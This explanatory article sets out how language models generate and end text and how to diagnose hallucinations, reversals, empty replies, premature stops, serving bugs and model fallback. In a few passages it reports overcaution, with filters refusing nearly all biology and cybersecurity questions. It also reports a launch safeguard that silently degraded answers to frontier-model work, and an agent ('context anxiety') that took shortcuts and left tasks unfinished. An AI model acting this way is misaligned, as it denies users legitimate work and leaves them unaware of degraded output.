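# Why language models hallucinate, reverse themselves and stop mid-answer

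## How a language model writes and ends an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by prediction. Given a question, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. This is usually called autoregressive generation. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all use models of this kind. Some newer systems produce a whole block of text at once, but they are still uncommon.

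A language model's answer may present an invented fact as certain, retract an earlier claim, or stop before it is complete. Different steps between the prompt and the last token produce these faults, so finding the cause of one requires knowing what happens at each step.

### From the prompt to a set of scores

A very short answer can show the whole process. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) gave a riddle to Qwen-2.5, a small open model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers set during training). Frank drives from New York to Philadelphia on Monday between 9:00 and noon, and returns by the same route on Tuesday between the same hours. Must there be some point on the road that he passes at the same time on both days? They told the model to answer only yes or no. It produced "Yes", which is correct, and then a special token that marks the end of the text.

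Before the model processes a prompt, software splits it into tokens. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters, replaces the most frequent pair of neighbours with a new symbol, and repeats. Baptista and colleagues demonstrate it on the string "abcababc". Replacing the most frequent pair, "ab", with "d" gives "dcddc". Replacing "dc", now the most frequent pair, with "e" gives "ede", which has three symbols instead of eight. Applied to a large body of text, the method produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words have one token each. The model therefore never receives letters as such. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give this as the reason models miscount the letters in a word.

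Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the model also encodes where in the text the token stands. From here on the most useful picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's own vector, and every layer adds its output to it:

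$$h^{(\text{final})} = h^{(0)} + \text{(sum of everything the layers added)}$$

The layers come in two alternating types. Attention layers move information between positions. For position $k$, an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within the layer) compares the vector there with the vector at each position $l$ up to and including $k$, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of what it finds:

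$$\text{addition at } k = \sum_{l \le k} a_{kl}\, V h_l, \qquad a_{kl} = \frac{e^{\langle Q h_k,\, K h_l\rangle}}{\sum_{j \le k} e^{\langle Q h_k,\, K h_j\rangle}}$$

Training sets the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. In the riddle, "same route" and "Tuesday" can affect what the model computes at the last token of the prompt only through attention heads. The other type of layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network), works on each position separately and combines what attention has gathered there. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a head that brings "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", after which an MLP layer strengthens the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as a single thing.

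Information in the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream is the only channel between layers, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally, so anything one layer passes to another, including any signal that an answer is doubtful, has to go through it. That makes the stream the natural place for experimenters to measure or intervene.

At the last position, a final matrix converts the finished vector into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues point out that even with every layer removed, the direct path from a token's vector to the logits can still carry simple statistics about pairs of tokens, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

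### From scores to an answer

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is a setting called temperature, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose only three tokens can follow the riddle, with made-up logits of 2 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 0 for "It". At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, "Yes" rises to 87%. At temperature 2, "Yes" falls to 51% and "It" rises to 19%. Temperature changes how far ahead the most likely token is, but not the order of the tokens.

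The program then picks a token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, while greedy decoding, the limit as temperature approaches zero, always takes the most probable one. Greedy decoding can still produce errors. In a small example from Baptista and colleagues, a model using greedy decoding, with no worked examples in the prompt, multiplied 473 by 45 and got 21385. The correct product is 21285, and random sampling made the model more likely to get it. Some users also cannot lower the temperature. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, which documents one of Anthropic's recent flagship models on Amazon's cloud, the temperature must be set to 1.0 or left unset.

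Whichever token wins joins the text, and the whole computation runs again with that token as part of the input. The probability of a complete answer $w_1 \dots w_n$ to a prompt $c$ is therefore a product:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c, w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

The probability of answering the riddle with just "Yes" is the probability of "Yes" after the prompt multiplied by the probability of the end token after "Yes". If these were 0.8 and 0.95, the whole answer would have probability 0.76. For a longer answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, the result is about 0.13, so sampling will usually pick a less likely token somewhere, even when one token is by far the most likely at every step. This is the probability of one exact wording, though. If a true statement can be worded in fifty ways, its probability is divided among all of them.

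Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer overall, because a slightly less likely token now may lead to a much more probable continuation. With ten thousand tokens to choose from, a hundred-token answer has $10^{400}$ possible forms, too many to search. Ordinary generation also never changes a token once it is in the text, and every later prediction is conditioned on it.

### How the answer ends

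The end token, often written EOS for "end of sequence", is in the model's vocabulary and gets a logit at each step like any other token. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives that its probability is the chance that a text ends after the tokens so far, given that it begins with them. This probability is an estimate of where similar texts stop, and no separate component checks whether the text has answered the question.

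In principle, a model might never produce the end token. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) calls the resulting infinite text a non-terminating sequence. In practice, two limits prevent this. The output cap is the largest number of tokens a request allows the model to produce, and the context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including both prompt and answer. Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, had a window of 4,096 tokens, or several pages of text. Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists a window of a million tokens for each of its current models, with at most 128,000 tokens of output. A developer can also specify a string of characters at which generation must stop. Providers usually report which of these events occurred, in a field called the stop reason.

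### Where the probabilities come from

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model goes through a huge body of text, about 15 trillion tokens in the case of Llama 3, and predicts the next token at every position. Each prediction receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. Because the penalty measures how well the model predicts the text, not whether its statements are true, a model can learn the form of a sentence very well without learning its content. Asked to continue "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it will produce a well-formed date whether or not the training text contained the right one. During pretraining, the tokens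 before each prediction always come from real documents, but when the model later writes answers, they also include its own output and any mistakes in it.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. One part, fine-tuning, applies the same penalty as pretraining to a much smaller set of texts, such as example answers to typical requests. In another part, reinforcement learning, the model generates complete answers, a scoring function that stands in for human preferences rates each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A second term in the objective keeps the model close to its earlier version so that it does not drift into strange text that happens to score well. Because the score applies to a whole answer, reinforcement learning can change how long answers are, how readily the model takes back a statement, and whether it is ever likely to write "I don't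 know".

### Three failures

A hallucination is a plausible false or unsupported statement presented as fact. On 11 November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. None had searched the web, and none abstained by replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also use the term for miscounting a letter in a word, an error caused by how tokens represent words and not by a missing fact, so calling an error a hallucination does not identify its cause.

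A reversal is an answer that asserts something and then withdraws or contradicts it. For example, the model might first answer the multiplication above with 21,385 and then show its working: 473 × 40 is 18,920, 473 × 5 is 2,365, and together they make 21,285. It then writes, "Wait, no, the answer is 21,285." The loop can't go back and change the first line, so the model can only correct an error by writing more text after it, and the reader sees both versions. In this example the final answer is correct, but a model can just as well abandon a correct statement for a false one.

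A premature stop is an answer that ends before it is complete. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes an extreme form in which Claude returns two or three tokens with no content, and the stop reason still records a natural end. This typically happens after the model has used an outside tool such as a calculator. If the developer's program inserts text immediately after each tool result, the conversation starts to look as if the user always speaks next, and Claude ends its turn to fit that pattern. An answer cut off by the output cap can look just as unfinished, but in that case the model never selected the end token.

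### Two ways of going beyond training

People often explain such failures by saying that a model has gone beyond its training data. The phrase covers two different situations.

A private person's birthday may not appear anywhere in a model's training text, and the model can't infer it from patterns in other birthdays. The model still produces a date, because softmax assigns a probability to every possible next token, whatever the input. The vectors that represent tokens let a model respond sensibly to sentences it has never seen, which is most of its usefulness, but they also let it respond to questions whose answers it can't work out.

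In the other case, the input is unfamiliar because it is longer than the training texts or different in kind, though the prompt may contain every fact the model needs. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) found an early example in small networks. Those trained to predict the end token did worse than those that weren't on outputs longer than the training examples. Their internal vectors had come to track length in a way that broke down outside the familiar range. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) recounts that, in a test on nested brackets, a model without an end token handled sequences up to ten times longer than its training examples. Networks of that size are a poor guide to models with million-token windows, but the distinction between a missing fact and an unfamiliar input still applies. Pasting the missing document into the prompt is a sensible remedy for an absent fact,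 but it makes matters worse when the problem is excessive length.

### Symptoms and first checks

The symptom a user sees rarely identifies the cause, but it suggests where to look first. The easiest way to check a suspicious detail is to ask for it several times. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for the same birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Such disagreement is strong evidence that the model is guessing. A model can also repeat the same error every time, so consistent answers are weaker evidence of knowledge.

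| What the user sees | Candidate causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| An invented detail | The fact is rare in the training data or absent from it; tokens represent the problem badly; the model misread the prompt | Ask again several times in fresh conversations and compare the details |
| "Wait, no" | An early token committed the answer to a mistake; post-training made retractions likely | Work out independently which version is right, the one before the retraction or the one after |
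| A sentence cut in the middle | The answer hit the output cap, filled the context window or contained a stop string; the model selected the end token too early | Read the stop reason |
| An empty reply | The model selected the end token at once, perhaps because of text placed after a tool result; a safety filter refused the request | Read the stop reason and the count of output tokens, then inspect the last messages sent |
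| Endless repetition | The end token's probability stays too low; greedy or low-temperature decoding keeps choosing the same continuation | Confirm that an outside limit ended the answer, then rerun at a higher temperature where the provider allows it |

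## Checking whether the serving system cut or altered the answer

The serving system consists of the chips that run the model and the software that picks tokens, counts them, screens the text and delivers it to users. It can cut an answer short, send the request to a different model or corrupt the text, even when nothing is wrong with the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training). These causes are the easiest to check because most of the evidence arrives with the answer, so it makes sense to rule them out before testing the model.

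### Reading the stop reason

Developers send requests through an API (an interface for programs), which returns the text, a stop reason and token counts. Chat apps usually show only the text, so someone investigating an app's answer needs the app's logs or has to repeat the request through the API.

The three large providers use different names for much the same events. Anthropic documents seven values, and Google's *Generating content* lists about twenty, several of them for images. OpenAI has two interfaces, Chat Completions and the newer Responses, which marks an unfinished answer as "incomplete" and gives a reason.

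| What ended the answer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model selected the end token | `end_turn` | `stop` (Chat Completions); status "completed" (Responses) | `STOP` |
| A stop string appeared | `stop_sequence` | `stop` (Chat Completions) | `STOP` |
| The answer reached the output cap | `max_tokens` | `length` (Chat Completions); `max_output_tokens` (Responses) | `MAX_TOKENS` |
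| The context window filled up | `model_context_window_exceeded` | `max_output_tokens` (Responses) | No separate value |
| The model called a tool | `tool_use`, or `pause_turn` if a loop of Anthropic's own tools hit its limit | `tool_calls` (Chat Completions) | Values for faulty or excessive calls only |
| A safety filter or refusal | `refusal` | `content_filter` | `SAFETY`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, `BLOCKLIST` and others |

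At Google and in OpenAI's Chat Completions, "stop" is ambiguous because it covers both a natural end and a stop string. A developer who sets "END" as a stop string and then asks for a Fortran program, which closes with that word, will get code that breaks off at the first END. Anthropic reports a stop string match separately and names the string. With the other two providers, the developer has to check the request for stop strings. If there are none, "stop" means that the model selected the end token.

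When a model calls a tool to run a calculation or a search, its answer pauses until the result comes back. Anthropic also pauses a turn after its own tools, such as web search, have run for ten rounds in one request. If an app displays the text during a pause and never sends the follow-up request, the reader sees only something like "Let me look that up."

The stop reason can also be missing. A request that fails returns an error code instead, such as 429 for too many requests. Many apps stream answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. In a stream from Claude, the stop reason is empty at the start and arrives in a later event. Google defines an empty value to mean that the model is still generating. A partial answer with no stop reason therefore suggests that the connection dropped or the app stopped reading too soon.

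Software between the provider and the developer may rename the values, so the provider's raw response is the safer record. For example, Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a refusal by Claude as `content_filter`.

### Comparing the token counts with the cap

Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer. OpenAI counts those hidden tokens toward the output cap, so a model can use up the cap before it finishes the visible answer.

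Suppose a developer sets the cap at 4,096 tokens and asks for a comparison of two contracts. The model spends 3,900 tokens on reasoning. That leaves

$$4{,}096 - 3{,}900 = 196 \text{ tokens}$$

for the answer, or roughly 150 English words, and the comparison breaks off in the middle of a sentence about the second contract. The response is marked "incomplete" with the reason `max_output_tokens`. The usage data show 4,096 output tokens, of which 3,900 were for reasoning. Someone who saw only the 150 words would probably suspect the model of stopping early.

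The length of the reasoning varies from one run to the next. If the model reasoned for 2,500 tokens on a second attempt, it would have 1,596 left, perhaps enough to finish. A cap that is slightly too low can therefore cause failures that look random. OpenAI says its models usually use between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and it advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. Lowering the reasoning effort saves tokens but may reduce quality, and developers can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship.

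OpenAI reports the total number of generated tokens as `completion_tokens` in Chat Completions and `output_tokens` in Responses. Google reports reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens, as `thoughtsTokenCount`, so a developer has to add the two counts to get the total.

OpenAI's Responses API gives the same stop reason for a full context window as for an exhausted output cap, but developers can also use the token counts to tell which limit ended the answer. If the output count equals the cap, the cap ended the answer. If the output count is lower, and input and output together fill the window, the conversation was too long. A developer can fix the first problem by raising the cap, but has to shorten the input to fix the second.

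### Empty replies

An empty reply gives the reader no text to examine, but the stop reason and the counts usually separate the possible causes.

| Stop reason | Output tokens | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Natural end | Two or three | The model ended its turn at once, often after a tool result |
| Output cap | Equal to the cap, all or nearly all reasoning | Reasoning used up the cap |
| Refusal | Zero | A safety filter declined the request before any output |
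| Natural end, or none | Anything, including a normal count | A fault in the service or the app lost the text |

The second row is easy to mistake for a broken API. In *Responses API*, a February 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user described responses that contained reasoning items but no message, although the usage data showed output tokens. The reason given was `max_output_tokens`, so the service was behaving as documented. Faults can also cause empty answers. OpenAI's *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* describes an outage on 17 June 2024 in which one of several faults was a bug that gave users empty completions.

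When text placed after a tool result causes an empty reply, the model selects the end token because of how the developer's program arranged the messages. Anthropic says that sending Claude's finished reply back without adding anything can also produce an empty reply. Resending the same messages won't help in either case. To check the first cause, the developer can send the tool result alone, with no text after it. If the empty replies stop, the message format was the cause. Anthropic suggests adding a new user message such as "Please continue" only as a last resort. This is a poor diagnostic test because it can produce an answer without showing why the earlier reply was empty.

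### Filters that stop a stream

Safety filters can act before the model writes anything or after part of the answer has reached the screen. In the second case, the reader sees a fluent paragraph stop partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat such output as incomplete and discard it. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* notes that content is empty when a filter blocks output during streaming.

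Anthropic warns that a dashboard tracking only error rates will miss Claude's refusals, because they arrive as successful responses. The response also has a category field for the kind of risk the filter detected, such as "cyber" or "bio". According to Anthropic, refusals by the model itself have the same stop reason, but a named category shows that a filter was responsible. An empty category is weaker evidence that the model itself refused, because some filter refusals don't map to any named category.

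A refusal doesn't show that the user asked for anything harmful. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate security and life-science work can trigger its filters. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5 use a probe that reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and the output. The checks cover files, search results, memory and connected tools as well as the user's question, so something other than the question may have triggered the refusal.

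### When another model takes over

When a model refuses a request, some services pass the request to another model. With Anthropic's fallback feature, the `model` field names the model that produced the returned message, and a marker in the content shows where one model took over from another.

Without streaming, the API discards the first model's partial answer and the second model starts again. With streaming, the second model continues from the text already on the screen but doesn't receive the first model's hidden reasoning. Having to finish an argument without that reasoning is a plausible source of contradictions, so when a streamed answer reverses itself, it is worth checking whether the reversal begins at the marker.

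Logs can show the wrong model when a handover happens mid-answer, because the stream's opening event is sent before the handover and contains the requested model's name. For about an hour after a handover, the API can also send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those turns carry no marker because no model refused them. The record of attempts in the usage data still shows which model answered.

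How often this happens depends a lot on the subject. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ran its Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5 fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of the tasks. Most of these fallbacks were on science questions. Safeguards were triggered on about 35 percent of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A handover would have been among the first things for a biologist using Fable 5 to suspect. These rates are for one model with the filters it had at launch, and Opus 5 fell back less often on cybersecurity requests.

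A handover can also lower the quality of the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the loss. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 percent when it took the test alone. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, each switch appeared in a separate log but not in the answer text.

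Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that, according to Anthropic's documentation, would make the model less effective, without notifying the user, on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic apologized after an outcry and replaced it with a visible fallback, the programmer Simon Willison reported. Until then, a user who got a poor answer to such a request would have seen no notice in the response that the safeguard might be the cause.

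### Faults that corrupt the text

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs that overlapped in time and did not involve the model weights.

A routing error sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a context window of a million tokens, which gave worse answers to them. The error began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users had a consistently bad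 experience while others saw nothing wrong.

A second bug, which began on 25 August, was a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

The remaining bug was in the step that picks the next token, and its effects were harder to recognize. Claude samples only from the most probable tokens, and the software that finds them has to compare numbers held on many chips. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had worked around one form of the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround,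 which exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens. The method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

In the riddle about Frank's drive, the correct token, "Yes", had a probability of 67%. If the software loses "Yes", the other two possible tokens share all the probability, and "No" rises from 24% to 73%. The reader gets a wrong answer that looks just like a hallucination, although the model gave the right answer the highest probability.

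User reports prompted the investigation. Anthropic's benchmarks had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated bad token, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Engineers confirmed the token-picking bug on Claude Haiku 3.5, found complaints about Opus 3 that fitted it, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools changed the result. Anthropic published the share of requests affected only for the routing error, so nobody outside the company can say how many answers the other two bugs damaged.

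The ChatGPT failure of 20 February 2024 was much more obvious. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) described nonexistent words and incomplete sentences. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the failure to an optimization. With certain arrangements of graphics chips, the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic produced incorrect results, so the model picked slightly wrong numbers for its tokens. Reports of strange answers alerted OpenAI. Seven minutes after posting its first notice, it said it had identified the issue, and about seven and a half hours later it declared service normal. It did not say what share of requests was affected.

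The app around the model can do similar damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes from March and April 2026 that made answers worse while the API worked normally:

- Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
- A bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, because it no longer had a record of why it had made earlier choices.
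- A new instruction told Claude to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Together with other prompt changes, it hurt coding quality, and a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop.

An answer shortened by such a hidden instruction ends naturally, with a token count far below the cap, so the response data alone can't show why it is short. InfoQ (2026) attributes the slow detection partly to staff using different builds of the program from those the public used. An outside developer, Stella Laurenzo, had meanwhile analysed 6,852 session files and found a shift from researching first to editing first. The postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in her audit, but it describes similar symptoms.

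### The order of checks

The cheapest checks come first:

1. Get the raw response. An error code or a missing stop reason points to the request or the connection.
2. Read the stop reason, then compare the output count with the cap, and input plus output with the context window.
3. Check which model answered.
4. Read the whole request, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), for stop strings, text after tool results and limits on length.
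5. Compare the time of the answer with the provider's status page and with recent updates to the app.
6. Repeat the request in a fresh conversation, directly through the API and, if possible, with the same model on another company's cloud.

If a bad answer coincides with an incident on the status page, that is weak evidence that the serving system caused it. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports figures from the network-testing company Ookla showing that, on 39 days in the first quarter of 2026, user complaints about Claude exceeded ten times their usual level. A bad answer could easily fall on one of those days by chance. A clean status page is also weak evidence that the serving system was working properly, since the routing error of 2025 ran for weeks before Anthropic explained it.

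Changing the host in the last step is more informative. Two of the three 2025 bugs did not affect Claude on other companies' clouds, and the Claude Code changes did not affect the API. If an error persists across hosts, a fault on one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

### What a rerun can show

Raising the cap is a good test when the stop reason indicates that the answer hit the token cap, provided the developer checks how many tokens the new run used. Suppose the contract comparison finishes on a second run with a cap of 16,000. If that run used 5,200 tokens, it needed more than the old cap of 4,096. If it used only 3,000, the model reasoned less this time and would have finished under the old cap too. If the first answer ended with the end token, the cap did not cut it off, and a longer second answer is probably due to chance in sampling.

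Successful reruns say little about rare faults. If a bug hits 0.8 percent of requests independently, ten reruns will all miss it with a probability of

$$0.992^{10} \approx 0.92$$

When the fault affected about 0.8% of requests, it would have taken about 370 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Even in the worst hour, when it affected 16% of requests, ten reruns would have missed it about 17% of the time. These figures assume that requests are independent, but messages in one conversation may keep going to the same server, so each rerun needs a fresh conversation.

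Some providers let a developer set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws used in sampling, to try to repeat an answer exactly. If the software, hardware and input stay the same, a run with a higher cap should reproduce the old text up to the cut and continue past it. That would be clear evidence that the cap alone ended the first answer. But a seed does not fix the probabilities, and a tiny rounding difference between two servers can change which token is chosen. For example, if the draw is 0.6650 and any draw below the probability of "Yes" selects "Yes", the model writes "Yes" at a probability of 0.6652 and something else at 0.6648. Every later token then follows from a different text, so a mismatch between two runs with the same seed does not prove a fault.

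An exact match doesn't prove that the service works correctly either, because a bug can make the same mistake every time. Anthropic's engineers isolated the token-picking bug by running the suspect operation on ordinary processors, where it gave correct results. Outsiders can make a similar comparison only for models with downloadable weights, by running the same model on their own hardware.

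## Finding why the model itself ended the answer early or never ended it

If the serving system did not cut an unfinished answer short, the model itself generated the end token too early. A model can also fail to generate the end token and repeat itself until it reaches the output cap. Both failures depend on the end token's probability relative to every other token's at each step, and on how the sampler (the software that picks tokens) uses those probabilities.

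### The end token as a competing choice

Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.1 percent at every step, whatever the text. The chance that an answer gets past 500 tokens is then

$$(1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.61$$

The average answer would run to 1,000 tokens, but one in ten would end within the first 105.

In a real answer, the end token's probability tends to be close to zero in the middle of a sentence and higher where the text could plausibly stop. If the 500 tokens form 20 sentences, and the end token has a probability of 2.5 percent after each sentence and zero elsewhere, the chance that the model continues past all 20 is $0.975^{20}$, or about 60 percent. This is almost the same result as with 500 risky steps, but the risk is concentrated in 20 of them, so the ends of sentences and paragraphs are the places to examine.

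The sampler also affects where an answer can end. Many services use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 90 percent and discards the rest. If the token that begins the next sentence has a probability of 92 percent, the sampler discards everything else, including an end token at 2.5 percent, and the answer can't end there.

### Why the most probable answer can be empty

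Take an answer of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. The probability of the whole is

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$$

If the end token has a probability of 0.02 at the first step, an empty answer is more probable than this one. It may be more probable than any other single answer, because a good answer's probability is split among its many possible wordings.

This hardly matters in ordinary generation. Sampling would return an empty answer about once in fifty attempts, and greedy decoding never would, because it would choose the first token with probability 0.8 over the end token with probability 0.02. The problem appears when software searches for the most probable complete text.

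In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for a translation model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was less probable than the best complete one found so far and still be certain of finding the most probable one. For 51.8 percent of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. This was true of almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

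The usual method at the time was beam search, which extends a fixed number of promising partial translations in parallel. With that number set to ten, it produced no empty translations, although it missed the most probable translation for 57.7 percent of sentences. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while exact search scored 2.1, so the system's quality depended on these search errors. Forbidding very short translations didn't remove the bias. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the source sentence's length, many of the most probable ones that remained were still less than half as long as the source.

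Chatbots don't search this way, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It still applies when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest total probability, because that rule favours short answers, even incomplete ones.

### What training with an end token does to length

A model that stops too early may have been able to continue correctly, or it may have had nothing useful left to write. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* distinguishes these cases by setting the end token's probability to zero, letting the model write past the correct length, and then cutting the text at the best place.

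One of their tasks translates commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. They trained small transformers on sequences of up to 22 actions and tested them on longer ones. The models got none right when they could end their own answers, and 53 percent right when the end token was blocked. Models trained without an end token got 58 percent right, so most of the avoidable loss came from stopping too soon. When the training examples went up to 36 actions, blocking the end token raised the score from zero to 100 percent.

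An older type of network, the LSTM, behaved differently. Blocking the end token raised its score only from 16 to 18 percent, while LSTMs trained without end tokens reached 61 percent. In the LSTM, learning where to stop had damaged the content as well. Once the end token became the most probable choice, the network's internal state stayed in one region, and when forced to continue, the network tended to repeat the last action or write unrelated actions.

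In German-to-English translation, the advantage of training without end tokens mostly disappeared. The experimenters suspect that real sentences contain other cues to length, which a model can learn whether or not it sees an end token. The experiment therefore supports blocking the end token as a test more than it supports any claim about how current chatbots stop.

### Habitual length

Current models learn when to stop largely from the example answers used in post-training. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for articles of 1,000 to 30,000 words on subjects such as the history of the Roman Empire. No model wrote more than about 2,000 words. The researchers checked that output caps hadn't cut the answers short, so the models had stopped on their own.

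To find the cause, they fine-tuned one model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of a set of 180,000 example answers. Each version left out answers above a different length.

| Longest example answer | Share of examples kept | Longest output from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The first version also lost more than a quarter of its examples, which could have had other effects. The second and third make a much cleaner comparison because they differ by about 2 percent of the examples. Even so, the longest output doubled. The pretraining text contained far longer documents, but that evidently wasn't enough to make the model write long answers.

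Bai and colleagues easily raised this limit by adding 6,000 training examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words, after which their models could write more than 10,000 words. To produce the examples, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o plan an article and then write one paragraph per request. GPT-4o normally stopped at about 2,000 words, but with this method it reached about 20,000, with some repetition between paragraphs. The same method is a convenient way to test closed models. If a model can write every section of a report separately but stops early when asked for the whole report, a lack of material isn't the reason it stops.

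Later tests found similar habits. *WritingBench* (2025) reports that most models typically produced no more than about 3,000 tokens, with Qwen-Max and a LongWriter model as the exceptions. In *LIFEBench* (2025), GPT-4o missed exact length targets by 31 percent on average. It scored 97 on instructions with a maximum length and 73 on those with a minimum, as one would expect from a model that tends to write short answers. These limits are probably out of date, because developers can raise them by adding long examples to the training data. A fixed habit is still a good explanation to check first when answers to very different requests end at about the same length.

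### Wrapping up near the context limit

A model can also end its work early because it has information about how much of its context window is left. Anthropic built Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track this during a conversation, and warns in its documentation that the model may try to wrap up work as the limit approaches.

Cognition, the company that makes the programming agent Devin, found that this could go wrong. When the model estimated that it was near the end of its window, it summarized its progress, took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety", and Fortune (2025) reported the finding in October. An instruction at the start of the prompt did not stop it, so Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end.

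As another remedy, Cognition turned on a window of a million tokens but never used more than 200,000 of them, and this worked well. The usable space stayed the same while the apparent space grew fivefold, which suggests that the apparent limit was the cause, although the larger window may also have sent requests to differently configured servers. Cognition's report describes what its engineers saw but gives no rate, so developers can't use it to estimate how often the problem occurs. For programs that compress or save old context, Anthropic recommends explaining this in the prompt and telling the model not to stop early.

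### A running estimate of the remaining length

All of these explanations would be easier to test if one could see, partway through an answer, how much more the model was going to write. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tried to read this from the residual stream. They used a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the stream by a learned weight and adds up the results:

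$$\hat{r}_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$, from all layers together, and $\hat{r}_t$ is the estimated number of tokens left. The model stays unchanged. The probe is too simple to do much computation of its own, so a good estimate means that the information is already in the stream in an accessible form.

They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two counting tasks and five sets of ordinary questions, covering mathematics, trivia and longer reasoning. One probe estimated the total length of the answer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On the ordinary questions, its average error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times that of a baseline that always guessed the median length for that set of questions.

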